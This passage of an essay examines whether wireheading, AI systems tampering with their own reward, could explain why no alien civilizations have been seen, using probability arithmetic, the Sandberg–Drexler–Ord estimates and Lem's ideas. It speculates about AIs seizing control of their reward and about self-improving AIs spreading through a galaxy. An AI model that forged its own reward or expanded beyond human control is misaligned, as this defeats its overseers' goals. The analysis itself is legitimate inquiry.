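To be the barrier, wireheading would have to stop an even larger share of AIs, because a civilization can try more than once. If each of the 1,000 civilizations builds 100 AIs independently, any of which could improve itself and spread, there are 100,000 chances for an exception. For an even chance of silence, fewer than one AI in about 144,000 can escape wireheading. The arguments for wireheading fall far short of establishing this. At best, they show that an agent with a certain kind of goal would tamper under certain conditions. No one has shown that 143,999 out of 144,000 builders would create such an agent and meet those conditions.

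### Shared causes

The calculation assumes that civilizations succeed or fail independently, which a skeptic can reject. If the same thing stops them all, a thousand civilizations provide no more chances for an exception than one does. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a common cause stops every civilization, and a 90% chance that each one independently has a 1% chance of escape. The overall chance of silence is then slightly more than 10%, instead of 0.004%.

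This is a good reply to the arithmetic, but the skeptic still has to say what the common cause is. The mathematics of reward is the same on every planet, so an alien AIXI with a delusion box would face the same choice as ours. But that doesn't mean every civilization would build a reward maximizer. Aliens, like people, could presumably build agents that rank states of the world instead, and such agents have no use for a forged reward. The common cause would have to steer every civilization away from these designs, or make the designs fail everywhere, despite differences in biology, history and politics.

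*Votum separatum* (Lem, 2013), an English excerpt from Lem's 1964 book, suggests that there may be countless types of intelligence, with different goals and ways of thinking. Human intelligence led to industry partly because of conditions on Earth, such as its reserves of coal. On a more turbulent planet, an intelligent species might deliberately change its own bodies to suit its surroundings instead of changing its surroundings. Such variety would help to explain why nobody has recognized a signal, but it also makes it less likely that every civilization stops for the same reason.

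### Few civilizations, or hidden ones

The skeptic can also argue that there were never 1,000 civilizations. If there have been only ten, the sky would probably be silent even if one in twenty escaped wireheading. But the fewer civilizations there have been, the less we need wireheading to explain the silence, and if there have been no others, we don't need it at all.

We can't infer much about how often intelligence evolves elsewhere from the fact that it evolved on Earth. In his reply to commentators, Chalmers discusses Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's argument that intelligence might be extraordinarily hard to evolve, and that anyone able to ask the question would still be on one of the rare planets where it had. Chalmers doesn't find this conclusive. He has some sympathy for the principle that people should favor theories on which there are more observers like them, which would make intelligence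 more common. He also notes that some intelligence evolved separately in octopuses, which we could have existed without.

Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the history of wireheading in The Conversation, argues that the silence needs no special explanation. In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), he, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord criticize the usual way of estimating the number of civilizations, which is to multiply a series of factors, such as the fraction of stars with planets and the fraction of suitable planets where life begins. People often use a single best guess for each factor, even though some are uncertain by many powers of ten.

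Sandberg, Drexler and Ord show why this matters with a simplified example. Suppose there are nine factors and the best guess for each is 0.1. One star in a billion then has a civilization, so a galaxy of 100 billion stars should have about 100, and there is practically no chance it has none. If each factor could instead equally well be anything from 0 to 0.2, the average number of civilizations is still 100, but the galaxy is empty about 21% of the time, because a few low factors can bring the product close to zero.

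Using more realistic estimates of the uncertainty, and taking into account that we have seen no sign of aliens, "Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" puts the chance that humanity is alone at 53% to 99.6% for the galaxy and 39% to 85% for the observable universe. The ranges are wide because it isn't clear how much weight the failure to see anyone should get. Even at the low ends, that failure shouldn't be very surprising.

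Finally, there may be exceptions that nobody can see. Lem points out that the more efficiently a message uses its channel, the more it resembles noise to someone who doesn't know the code, so radio telescopes may already be receiving conversations that astronomers take for background radiation. Astronomers might also mistake the by-products of an alien energy source for a natural phenomenon. The opposite mistake is possible too. Kardashev thought certain very distant objects might be transmitting civilizations, but most astrophysicists disagreed, and Lem thought the astrophysicists were probably right.

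If some AIs were exceptions that we couldn't detect, wireheading would no longer conflict with the arithmetic, but this wouldn't support the skeptic's case. If an AI could become superintelligent and spread through its galaxy without anyone on Earth noticing, the silence would be no reason to think that none has.

### Silence as evidence

The skeptic could still hope to find some support in the fact that no one has seen an alien civilization. An intelligence explosion elsewhere might well have produced a visible one. If wireheading stops explosions everywhere, we are more likely to see none, so seeing none should increase confidence in the skeptic's claim at least slightly.

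The size of the increase depends on e, the probability of a silent sky if the skeptic is wrong. Observing silence can multiply the odds in favor of the skeptic's claim by at most 1/e, and it does so only if the claim guarantees silence. If e is 50%, perhaps because there is a good chance that humanity is alone, the odds can at most double, so someone who began with 10% confidence in the claim would end with no more than 18%. If e is 90%, they would end with no more than 11%.

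However, the claim doesn't guarantee silence, because a species might colonize its galaxy without superintelligent machines even if AIs stop improving themselves. Fermi's colleagues did not assume that colonization required such machines. If the chance of silence is 60% when the skeptic is right and 50% when the skeptic is wrong, observing silence raises confidence in the skeptic's claim only from 10% to about 12%.

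Other explanations for the silence could make even this small increase smaller. A Cato Unbound essayist has spent thirty years cataloging proposed explanations and has found more than a hundred. Civilizations might destroy themselves before they can build advanced AI, find that travel between stars takes too many resources, or have good reasons to hide. Each explanation that makes silence likely without wireheading increases e. There is also a selection effect, because nobody could have evolved on a planet that an expanding AI had already taken apart. Observers would therefore tend to find their own neighborhood empty even if such AIs were fairly common elsewhere.

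We also can't tell from the silence when any wireheading happened. An AI might go through an intelligence explosion, seize control of its reward and then stay quietly on its planet. That would fit Bach's original joke but not the skeptic's claim. From Earth, the planet would look the same as one where self-improvement had stalled at the start.
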